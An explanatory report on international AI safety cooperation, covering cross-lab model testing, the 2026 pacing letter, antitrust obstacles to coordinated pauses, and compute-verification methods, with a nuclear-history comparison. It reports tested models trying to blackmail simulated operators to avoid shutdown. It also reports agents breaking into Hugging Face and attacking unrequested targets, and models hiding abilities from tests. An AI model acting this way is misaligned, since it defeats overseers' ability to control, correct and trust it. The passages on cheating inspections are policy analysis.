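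In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's already released models. Each company ran its own tests over the network, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

In one OpenAI test of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operator to avoid being shut down when testers gave them a strong reason and an obvious opportunity.

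A company that tests only its own models may never find out what its tests miss, so an exchange like this is useful even between competitors. But this one was about the easiest to arrange, because the models were already on sale and both companies were American.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, handles more routine exchanges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. For instance, if OpenAI finds a way to word requests that gets past its safeguards, it can warn Google, whose models may have the same weakness. The agreement covers members, and none of those six companies is Chinese.

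### Have American and Chinese developers worked together?

Employees of American and Chinese AI developers have talked and helped write the same documents. None of the accounts cited here describes an American and a Chinese developer testing each other's models or sharing safety data.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, so even these private talks depended on governments allowing them.

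Chinese developers have also signed safety commitments. Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed separate domestic commitments on matters such as testing and safety teams.

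Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of American companies but have published less about how they carry them out. METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, none of them Chinese.

A test like the one in August 2025 would be much harder to arrange between, say, Anthropic and Alibaba. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries it doesn't support, including China, wherever those companies operate. Alibaba's testers would need an exception to this policy, in addition to meeting any export law requirements. Anthropic has also accused Chinese developers of copying its models through distillation, so it would probably worry that a large batch of test questions was an attempt to collect training data.

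Anthropic's testers can download many Chinese models and test them without asking permission. They could publish the results, which would be useful to Alibaba's engineers, but Alibaba couldn't download Claude and test it the same way.

Government rules further limit what companies and scientists can arrange. The June export order barred foreigners from testing Fable on the basis of nationality alone, and some Chinese researchers reportedly need permission to travel to meetings. The American threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified, so an American company that knew its model had crossed it might be unable to tell a foreign scientist why.

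### The employees' letter

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people soon signed it. According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. "Automated" development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories want the means to slow this development but do not ask anyone to slow it yet, so their request is narrower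 than some headlines suggested.

Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

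The prisoner's dilemma in that title is the main reason the letter went to a government. Two developers may both prefer slowing down to racing, but if only one slows, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and someone still builds the dangerous model. So each keeps going unless it can be sure the other has stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused.

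### Which steps can a company take alone?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

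His plan has three steps. The table sets them beside the employees' letter.

| Proposal | What companies can do themselves | What they need governments for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees | Invite them in, as Anthropic promised to do immediately | Making every frontier developer do the same |
| Shared safety standards and limits on speed among developers in democracies | Agree on some standards | Mediation or an antitrust waiver for some limits, and rules for companies that won't cooperate |
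| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | Nothing that Amodei's outline assigns to them | Negotiating terms and checking compliance |
| Tools for pacing automated AI research (the letter) | The letter's one-sentence request is not addressed to them | Supporting an international effort to build the tools |

Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. They could support the first step with little legal risk, since a company can let evaluators in without making an agreement with a competitor.

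In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) reports that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He proposes five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. His plan would let the government block a model's release and its training or use inside the company, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

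A company can slow itself down without permission, and at least two have. But a six-week delay at Anthropic doesn't slow Google or DeepSeek, and it might even help them catch up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had imagined in its scenario *AI 2040* that international coordination would come before serious American regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may have to come first. That order seems more realistic, because American negotiators could hardly offer China a limit on training when no American law lets the government impose one.

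### Why competition law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*), without hearing any justification.

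A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building better models until safety research caught up would be an agreement among competitors to supply less. A judge might see it much like an agreement among three cement makers to shut their kilns every other month. A court wouldn't consider whether the cement makers' town benefited from cleaner air.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been fixed.

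The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little for a court to object to. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court may find it illegal without considering the safety argument. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

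A pause works better when companies commit to it, notify each other, check each other and punish cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same actions to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A safety justification might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from states, which could sue even if federal officials had promised not to.

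*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that companies jointly fund safety research while each sets its own schedule. An existing law on joint research partly protects such work. The mutual tests of 2025 and the Forum's warnings also look much safer under antitrust law than a pause, since no company agreed to sell less. Felstead argued in an earlier Lawfare piece that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

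Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, because they would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. This would solve the problem within the United States, but an American waiver wouldn't bind foreign authorities. A pact that included a Chinese developer might still have to satisfy Chinese authorities, and European ones if the companies sold their models in Europe.

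### Are the companies asking for a cartel?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new companies and protect the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing development. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

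The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It reports that METR, one of the organisations Amodei suggests, is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

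Anthropic's delay of its own training counts against the most cynical reading, since it gave competitors six weeks. But the evidence for the delay is the company's own account, and a delay hurts a company in the lead less than one in third place. The blogger thezvi objects instead, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even Anthropic's best practices remain "woefully inadequate".

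These objections are good reasons not to let the companies write the terms of a waiver, but they don't show that a pause would be useless. Felstead, who wants a pause to be legally possible, also opposes any general exemption. A narrow waiver could allow developers to share test results and stop at agreed danger points, but forbid them to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Officials would have to supervise it. That might reassure Americans who fear a cartel, but it would also mean that the US government was present whenever the companies discussed stopping.

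### OpenAI's idea of a body that might include China

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, suggested in 2026 that the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, possibly with China as a member. The Cairo Review reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Triolo considers this an important change of tone for an American developer and would start with a few subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, advance notice of risky releases and incident reports.

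OpenAI's formal proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) are more cautious. The paper calls for "democratic nations" to develop compatible rules, trusted channels for sharing information and joint responses to serious incidents. It proposes building on the network of government testing institutes, which did not include China at its founding. It also calls for tighter export controls, and for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. The paper doesn't contradict Lehane's idea, but a Chinese official who read both might reasonably ask which one OpenAI would lobby for.

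Amodei's plan has a similar tension, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination in his September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. It also notes that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

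China Daily, a state newspaper, called the American companies' plan a response to Chinese competition. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, whose third step includes China and who writes that the steps need not come strictly in order. China Daily also supported official talks with Washington on risks that neither country can manage alone.

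Neither company could create such an inspectorate, because states would have to set it up, pay for it and let the inspectors in. OpenAI can propose one, and could perhaps volunteer to be inspected first.

### Do unofficial channels matter more now, or less?

Hostile governments have fewer ways to learn each other's real concerns. Triolo warns that if China is shut out of every serious forum, Beijing will be more likely to see American safety rules as a way to hold China back. Scientists can keep some contact going and bring knowledge that a finance minister lacks. Triolo thinks the official dialogue will help only if people with real experience of AI and cybersecurity take part.

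A model of the race between two countries gives another reason to think scientists matter. The New Indian Express describes a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty over whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If the model is right, a convincing experiment published by scientists whom Beijing trusts might do more than another export rule. We can't use such a simple two-player model to work out how convincing the experiment would have to be.

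The case against unofficial channels is that the people in them can deliver less than they used to. In 2024, Zhipu signed the same commitments as OpenAI at a summit in Seoul. If Anthropic promised today to give Shanghai AI Laboratory early access to a model, the US government would probably try to stop it. A Chinese developer might need an export licence to send its hacking tests to London. The scientists in the International Dialogues could once hope to persuade the people who controlled a company's models, but those people may now need an official's permission to act on the advice.

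Caution also affects what people say at unofficial meetings. A Chinese researcher who expects to report on the meeting to an official can explain why a test misses agents that hide their abilities, but she is much less likely to mention that her own laboratory's newest model hid its abilities last week. An American engineer with a security clearance has the same problem. Unofficial meetings are therefore a poor substitute for an incident channel, because participants are least free to give the most urgent warnings. They are still good for improving tests and working out what a red line should mean, and they may be the only place where some of these people meet.

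## Which technical safety work can rival states share?

Rival states can probably share safety protocols and research on verification at fairly low risk. Shared computers and tests for dangerous abilities call for more caution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) bases this conclusion on judgement rather than measurement. Verification would matter most if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, but its methods are not ready. Inspectors could find most very large data centres today but could not yet prove what the chips inside had been computing.

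### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues picked four areas in which governments or scientists were already cooperating or had called for cooperation, and asked how far joint work in each area would create four risks. They drew on published research and basic game theory, ran no experiments, and did not compare the benefits of the four areas. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the paper is a Western estimate of what both sides could accept.

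Joint safety research might advance AI capabilities in ways that make AI more dangerous everywhere, or that help the rival more than one's own side. Cooperation could also expose secrets about technology other than AI. For example, modeling how an AI-enabled attack would affect a country's digital infrastructure may require a detailed description of that infrastructure. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

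| Area | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

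All sixteen entries in the table are the authors' judgement, which they call a preliminary assessment. Verification rates better than evaluations by only half a step in three of the four columns, a small difference on a scale that nobody has measured. The paper's data cover co-authorship instead. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

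Protocols are best suited to sharing because they mostly contain what both sides already know, such as how to report an incident or what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Even with protocols, governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own industries.

Verification suits cooperation between rival states because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. Proving how much computation went into a model, for example, doesn't improve the model. The two sides can also agree in advance what they will check, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they let each other's aircraft fly overhead with sensors of a fixed resolution. The paper describes greater risks in developing the equipment. Engineers who design a checking device may have to disclose how their chips work, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance.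 The paper suggests developing such devices in the open and paying people to find flaws. Joint development also has an advantage, since neither state would have much faith in a device that the other had designed alone.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a model for cyberattacks. Evaluations are risky because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction in. Tests for dangerous abilities also contain dangerous knowledge. But in both areas, some work is safer to share. Two rivals could share general-purpose testing software, or compare how often their models produce false or biased statements,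 without revealing much.

### Does safety research help a rival anyway?

Some experts regard any cooperation on AI with a rival as a security risk because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, which improves both its safety and its performance.

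The objection applies to reliability too. Suppose American scientists found a way to stop AI agents from breaking out of their test environments and shared it with Chinese colleagues. A military that had avoided agents because it couldn't control them might then start using them.

The paper responds that the danger depends on the kind of research, so states can choose areas where it is small and stick to knowledge that both sides already have. It also suggests that a leading state might want to share some techniques. If a method reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without permission, a rival's use of it would make everyone safer. If a project would advance dangerous abilities, that may be a reason for a state not to do it even alone.

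This reply works well for protocols and most verification. It works less well for research on making models behave as intended, where the objection is strongest, because the paper doesn't rate that research as an area. A government could accept every entry in the table and still reasonably refuse to share its best method for controlling agents.

### A worked example: reporting large training runs

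The United States and China could agree to tell each other about every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number that also appears in China's draft export controls. The AI company employees who signed July's letter asked for tools that could support agreements like this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

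Counting operations is a rough substitute for measuring danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer rules against dangerous AI itself, but think people understand the dangers too poorly to write such rules. They therefore look for large training runs and exclude computers too small to support one.

One country declares a data centre with 40,000 chips and reports no run above the limit. To see whether it could have carried one out in 90 days, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve, and by the number of seconds:

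40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each chip is as fast as an Nvidia H100, which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training.
- The chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.
- All of them work on a single run for the whole 90 days, and none breaks down.

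So the data centre could have slightly exceeded the limit. But the first two figures are round numbers chosen for this example, and the answer is sensitive to them. At 30% of top speed, the total falls to 9.3 × 10²⁵, just under the limit. If the developer trained at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the speed, the total would rise to about 2.5 × 10²⁶. Inspectors can count chips to show that a violation was possible, but they would have to look at what the chips were doing to tell whether one occurred.

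### What could an inspector check without seeing the weights?

A developer would not let a rival's inspectors copy its weights, and inspectors don't need to copy them to verify an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into checking that declared work is what the developer claims and checking that nobody did large-scale work without declaring it.

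Suppose the developer declares that over the 90 days it used its 40,000 chips for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and for answering users' questions, which took another 6 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could first count the chips, then estimate the total operations performed from power use recorded by sensors on the machines. If they estimated 1.2 × 10²⁶, then 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be missing from the declaration. That is well below the limit, but four such gaps in a year would add up to a reportable run, so the inspectors would need to keep a running total.

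Next, they could check the declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the weights. Later the inspectors would choose some intervals at random. For each one, a secure computer would start from the saved copy, repeat the declared training and check whether the result matched the next copy. The inspectors would learn only whether it did. If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

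The two countries would still have to agree on a computer that both trusted. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides inspect and oversee. The developer would do its ordinary work at home and bring the saved material to this neutral site for checking. The site could also run tests on the model without revealing its weights to the inspectors. The test questions would be kept secret from the developer so that it could not train the model to pass.

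Inspectors can also interview staff. A run of this size needs many engineers, and one of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well they would work. Their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were.

### How ready are these methods?

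In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify the pooling of resources for a common project, but were much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI weapons. The table shows the state of the main methods in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | What it could check | How far along it is |
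|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Usable soon, effectiveness unknown |
| Timing signals | Roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated |
| Confidential computing | A model's properties, without exposing it | On sale and piloted, but perhaps not secure against a major power |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run took place | Researchers have published methods, but a developer might fool them |
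| Power sensors and network taps | Whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Proposed, with hardware and analysis still to develop |
| Full cryptographic proofs | Which model produced an answer | Too slow for large models |

Confidential computing uses features built into a chip to run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data. Nvidia already sells chips that can do this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used the technology to run agreed code on data that each wanted to keep private. Harack thinks companies and testing institutes could use this approach widely now. But its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China, and he would not trust it with state secrets. The two Harack publications are therefore less contradictory than they look, since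 a company can use the technology to reassure an auditor today, but a treaty needs technology that works even when a powerful state tries to cheat.

A state that holds the chips can open and probe them for as long as it likes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between today's commercial protections and ones that could withstand such tampering "remains substantial but is narrowing".

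Timing signals can limit how far away a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server within a thousandth of a second, it can be at most 150 kilometres away. The technique has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary. Chip companies don't seem keen on it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying there is no evidence that AI chips have been diverted, and then describes vendors openly selling export-controlled chips in Shenzhen.

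Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee, since they rely on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that these proofs take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. It proposes checking samples of the computation instead, which is faster but gives statistical confidence rather than proof.

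Baker and colleagues would place network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, between the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes watching the connection between the whole cluster and the outside world. This would avoid putting a trusted device on every chip, but it leaves open how to tell whether the declared work obeys the rules.

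Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of these answers are still theoretical. The researchers expect cheats to evade the technical methods until much more research is done. One unsolved problem is that a developer could design its data and code to pass the repeat test.

### What would stay hidden?

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on training is lowered.

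Cooling equipment is currently the best clue for spotting a data centre. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks oddly large for the building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

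The table below combines these findings with the assumptions of the worked example.

| Chips at an undeclared site | Operations in 90 days | Time needed to reach 10²⁶ | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | About 8 years | Often not |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | About 290 days | Mostly, unless the owner hid it |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | About 29 days | Yes, unless the owner managed to hide it, which would be difficult |

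A cheater with 10,000 well-hidden chips could therefore break the agreement in under a year. There may be enough untraced chips to do this. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

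New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

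A lower limit would make the search much harder. One of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under the same assumptions, the hundred chips in a container could reach that limit in about 290 days. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit that catches every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years.

Some violations need hardly any computation. If someone steals a model's weights, or downloads them from a developer that publishes them, there is no large training run to detect. The power used to run a few copies of a model for a cyberattack could also fall within the power sensors' margin of error.

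These estimates could err in either direction. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study that used public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the estimates of what a determined state could conceal are very uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not study the legal and political obstacles to inspection.

### What changes when governments take part?

Government involvement since 2025 has probably harmed cooperation on evaluations more than on other technical safety work. British and American institutes had published joint tests by the time Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Now the National Security Agency keeps its threshold for dangerous hacking ability secret, and China's draft export list would restrict some of the tools that testers use. For hacking tests, officials on both sides would probably rate the risk of exposing secrets higher than "moderate".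 Confidential computing could help a little by letting two allies run a secret test on a secret model and share only the score, but they would first have to trust the hardware with classified material. Tests of ordinary reliability, or of languages that models handle less well, are easier to share because they contain few secrets.

Government involvement has hindered work on protocols the least. Scientists can still draft them, and China's draft offers automatic export licences for work on international standards. A government-backed protocol is also more likely to change what developers do, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that the science can get worse when a process becomes too political. A common definition of an AI incident would be a useful place to start, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing also needs one.

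A shared research cluster looks harder to build than it did in 2025. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, American officials might have to approve a joint cluster before Chinese companies could use much of it, even if the cluster were in a third country. Shared testing software faces fewer obstacles because it doesn't give anyone access to a large number of chips.

Verification stands to benefit most from government involvement. A company can open only its own data centres to inspectors, but a government could legally require every company on its territory to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues allow for this by treating the state as responsible for proving compliance and controlling its own companies. China already plans a national system to monitor computing capacity, which could give its officials much of the information they would need for a declaration.

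Governments can also attach conditions to chip exports. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to confirm where exported chips are, including audits at the customer's site and timing signals from a trusted server. The bill is about smuggling rather than treaties, and it would have Americans inspect other countries' chips without letting those countries inspect American ones. But the same equipment could support an agreement if both sides accepted it.

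However, governments with a larger role in AI also have more computers that they won't let outsiders see. If the United States moved its most advanced training into a secure military facility, China would be least likely to see the training run it most wanted to check. An agreement that exempted military sites would leave an obvious place to cheat, but one that included them would need equipment that could verify compliance without exposing state secrets, and nobody has built it yet.

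Researchers could start building that equipment before there is a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which one team builds a device and others try to defeat it. American and Chinese teams could attack each other's designs, using ordinary chips and a small model with no secrets in it. China's reported travel limits could keep some of the best researchers from taking part.

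## What did state control do to cooperation in nuclear science?

State control cut nuclear scientists off from foreign colleagues, sometimes for decades. The United States shut Britain out of its nuclear weapons work in 1946 and did not share weapon designs with it again until 1958. But when governments wanted cooperation, they could let scientists into places that no private researcher could have visited. In the 1990s, the United States let its weapons scientists help Russia guard plutonium and uranium. It also let them begin similar work with China, but that work stopped in 1999 after allegations of Chinese spying. The comparison with AI is limited, mainly because private companies hold most AI technology.

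### How Britain lost access and got it back

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec that neither country would use the weapon without the other's consent. But according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prevented the United States from sharing responsibility for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

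The Act also ended most technical exchange. It moved nuclear energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. Britain's Foreign Office reprinted the 1954 definition in its *Agreement for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955). The definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, or the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Anything that fits the definition is secret without anyone having to classify it, so a physicist's new idea about warheads is Restricted Data as soon as she has it.

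An American weapons scientist could therefore no longer answer a former British colleague's question about plutonium production. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Commission share certain Restricted Data with other countries if the president approved and Congress's atomic energy committee was informed. The 1955 agreement allowed slightly more sharing.

Meanwhile, Britain built its own weapons, which helped it regain access. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a much broader agreement the next day. Under the U.S. Code, the president may share some weapons information with an ally that makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, but may share design information only with allies that have already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain qualified by duplicating much of the American work, having tested an atomic bomb in 1952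 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Even then, the country with the information decided what to send. Under the treaty text published by the United Nations, each side is to pass on design information when it judges, after consulting the other, that the recipient needs it to improve its weapons. American law still barred the transfer of complete weapons and finished nuclear components. According to Hansard, when an MP asked whether this meant expensive duplication, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan answered that the agreement could only conform to the Act of Congress.

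CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)* (1958) records that the agreement came into force on 4 August 1958. A year later the governments extended it to let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads. IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2014)* (2014) includes amendments up to July 2014, so this exchange has lasted far longer than the break before it.

Historians disagree about why the United States became less secretive in the 1950s, particularly about civilian nuclear technology. The usual explanation is that President Eisenhower thought it safer to share the technology under strict rules than to let it spread without any. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller call such accounts incomplete. They argue that each superpower led a group of countries and competed with the other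 for influence, partly by shaming its rival and offering better terms. The superpowers also cooperated to keep nuclear assistance under control, which helped to produce the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Colgan and Miller are right, a government may share technology because it fears losing followers, whatever it thinks about safety.

### Locks that a rival could know about

In the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, officials also worried that an ally might seize an American nuclear weapon in Europe or that somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. These locks, now called permissive action links, prevent anyone without the right code from detonating the weapon.

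Washington had a reason to tell Moscow about the locks, because a Soviet officer who fired a weapon without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them publicly in December 1962. Soviet officials could learn what the locks did without getting the circuits or the codes. It is hard to say what this achieved, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their generals and may have put controls on their weapons without the American example.

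The locks also made it easier to spread nuclear weapons. Kennedy had stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install the locks. This supports the objection that safety research can encourage wider use of a dangerous technology.

China later asked the United States for help with the same technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request back to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. That is a weak objection, since the treaty is mainly meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb and China had had it since 1964. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia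 might have given China the help instead.

### Securing Russia's nuclear material

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at institutes desperately short of money. In 1993, the Pentagon and Russia's atomic energy ministry signed an agreement to secure this material. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*, it made very little progress until the US Energy Department, at its laboratories' insistence, let them work directly with Russian laboratories. Charles Curtis, the department's under secretary, provided the first money in April 1994.

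Many of the scientists already knew each other. Physicists from Los Alamos and from Arzamas-16, the lab that developed the first Soviet atomic bomb, had been doing basic research together since soon after the Cold War ended.

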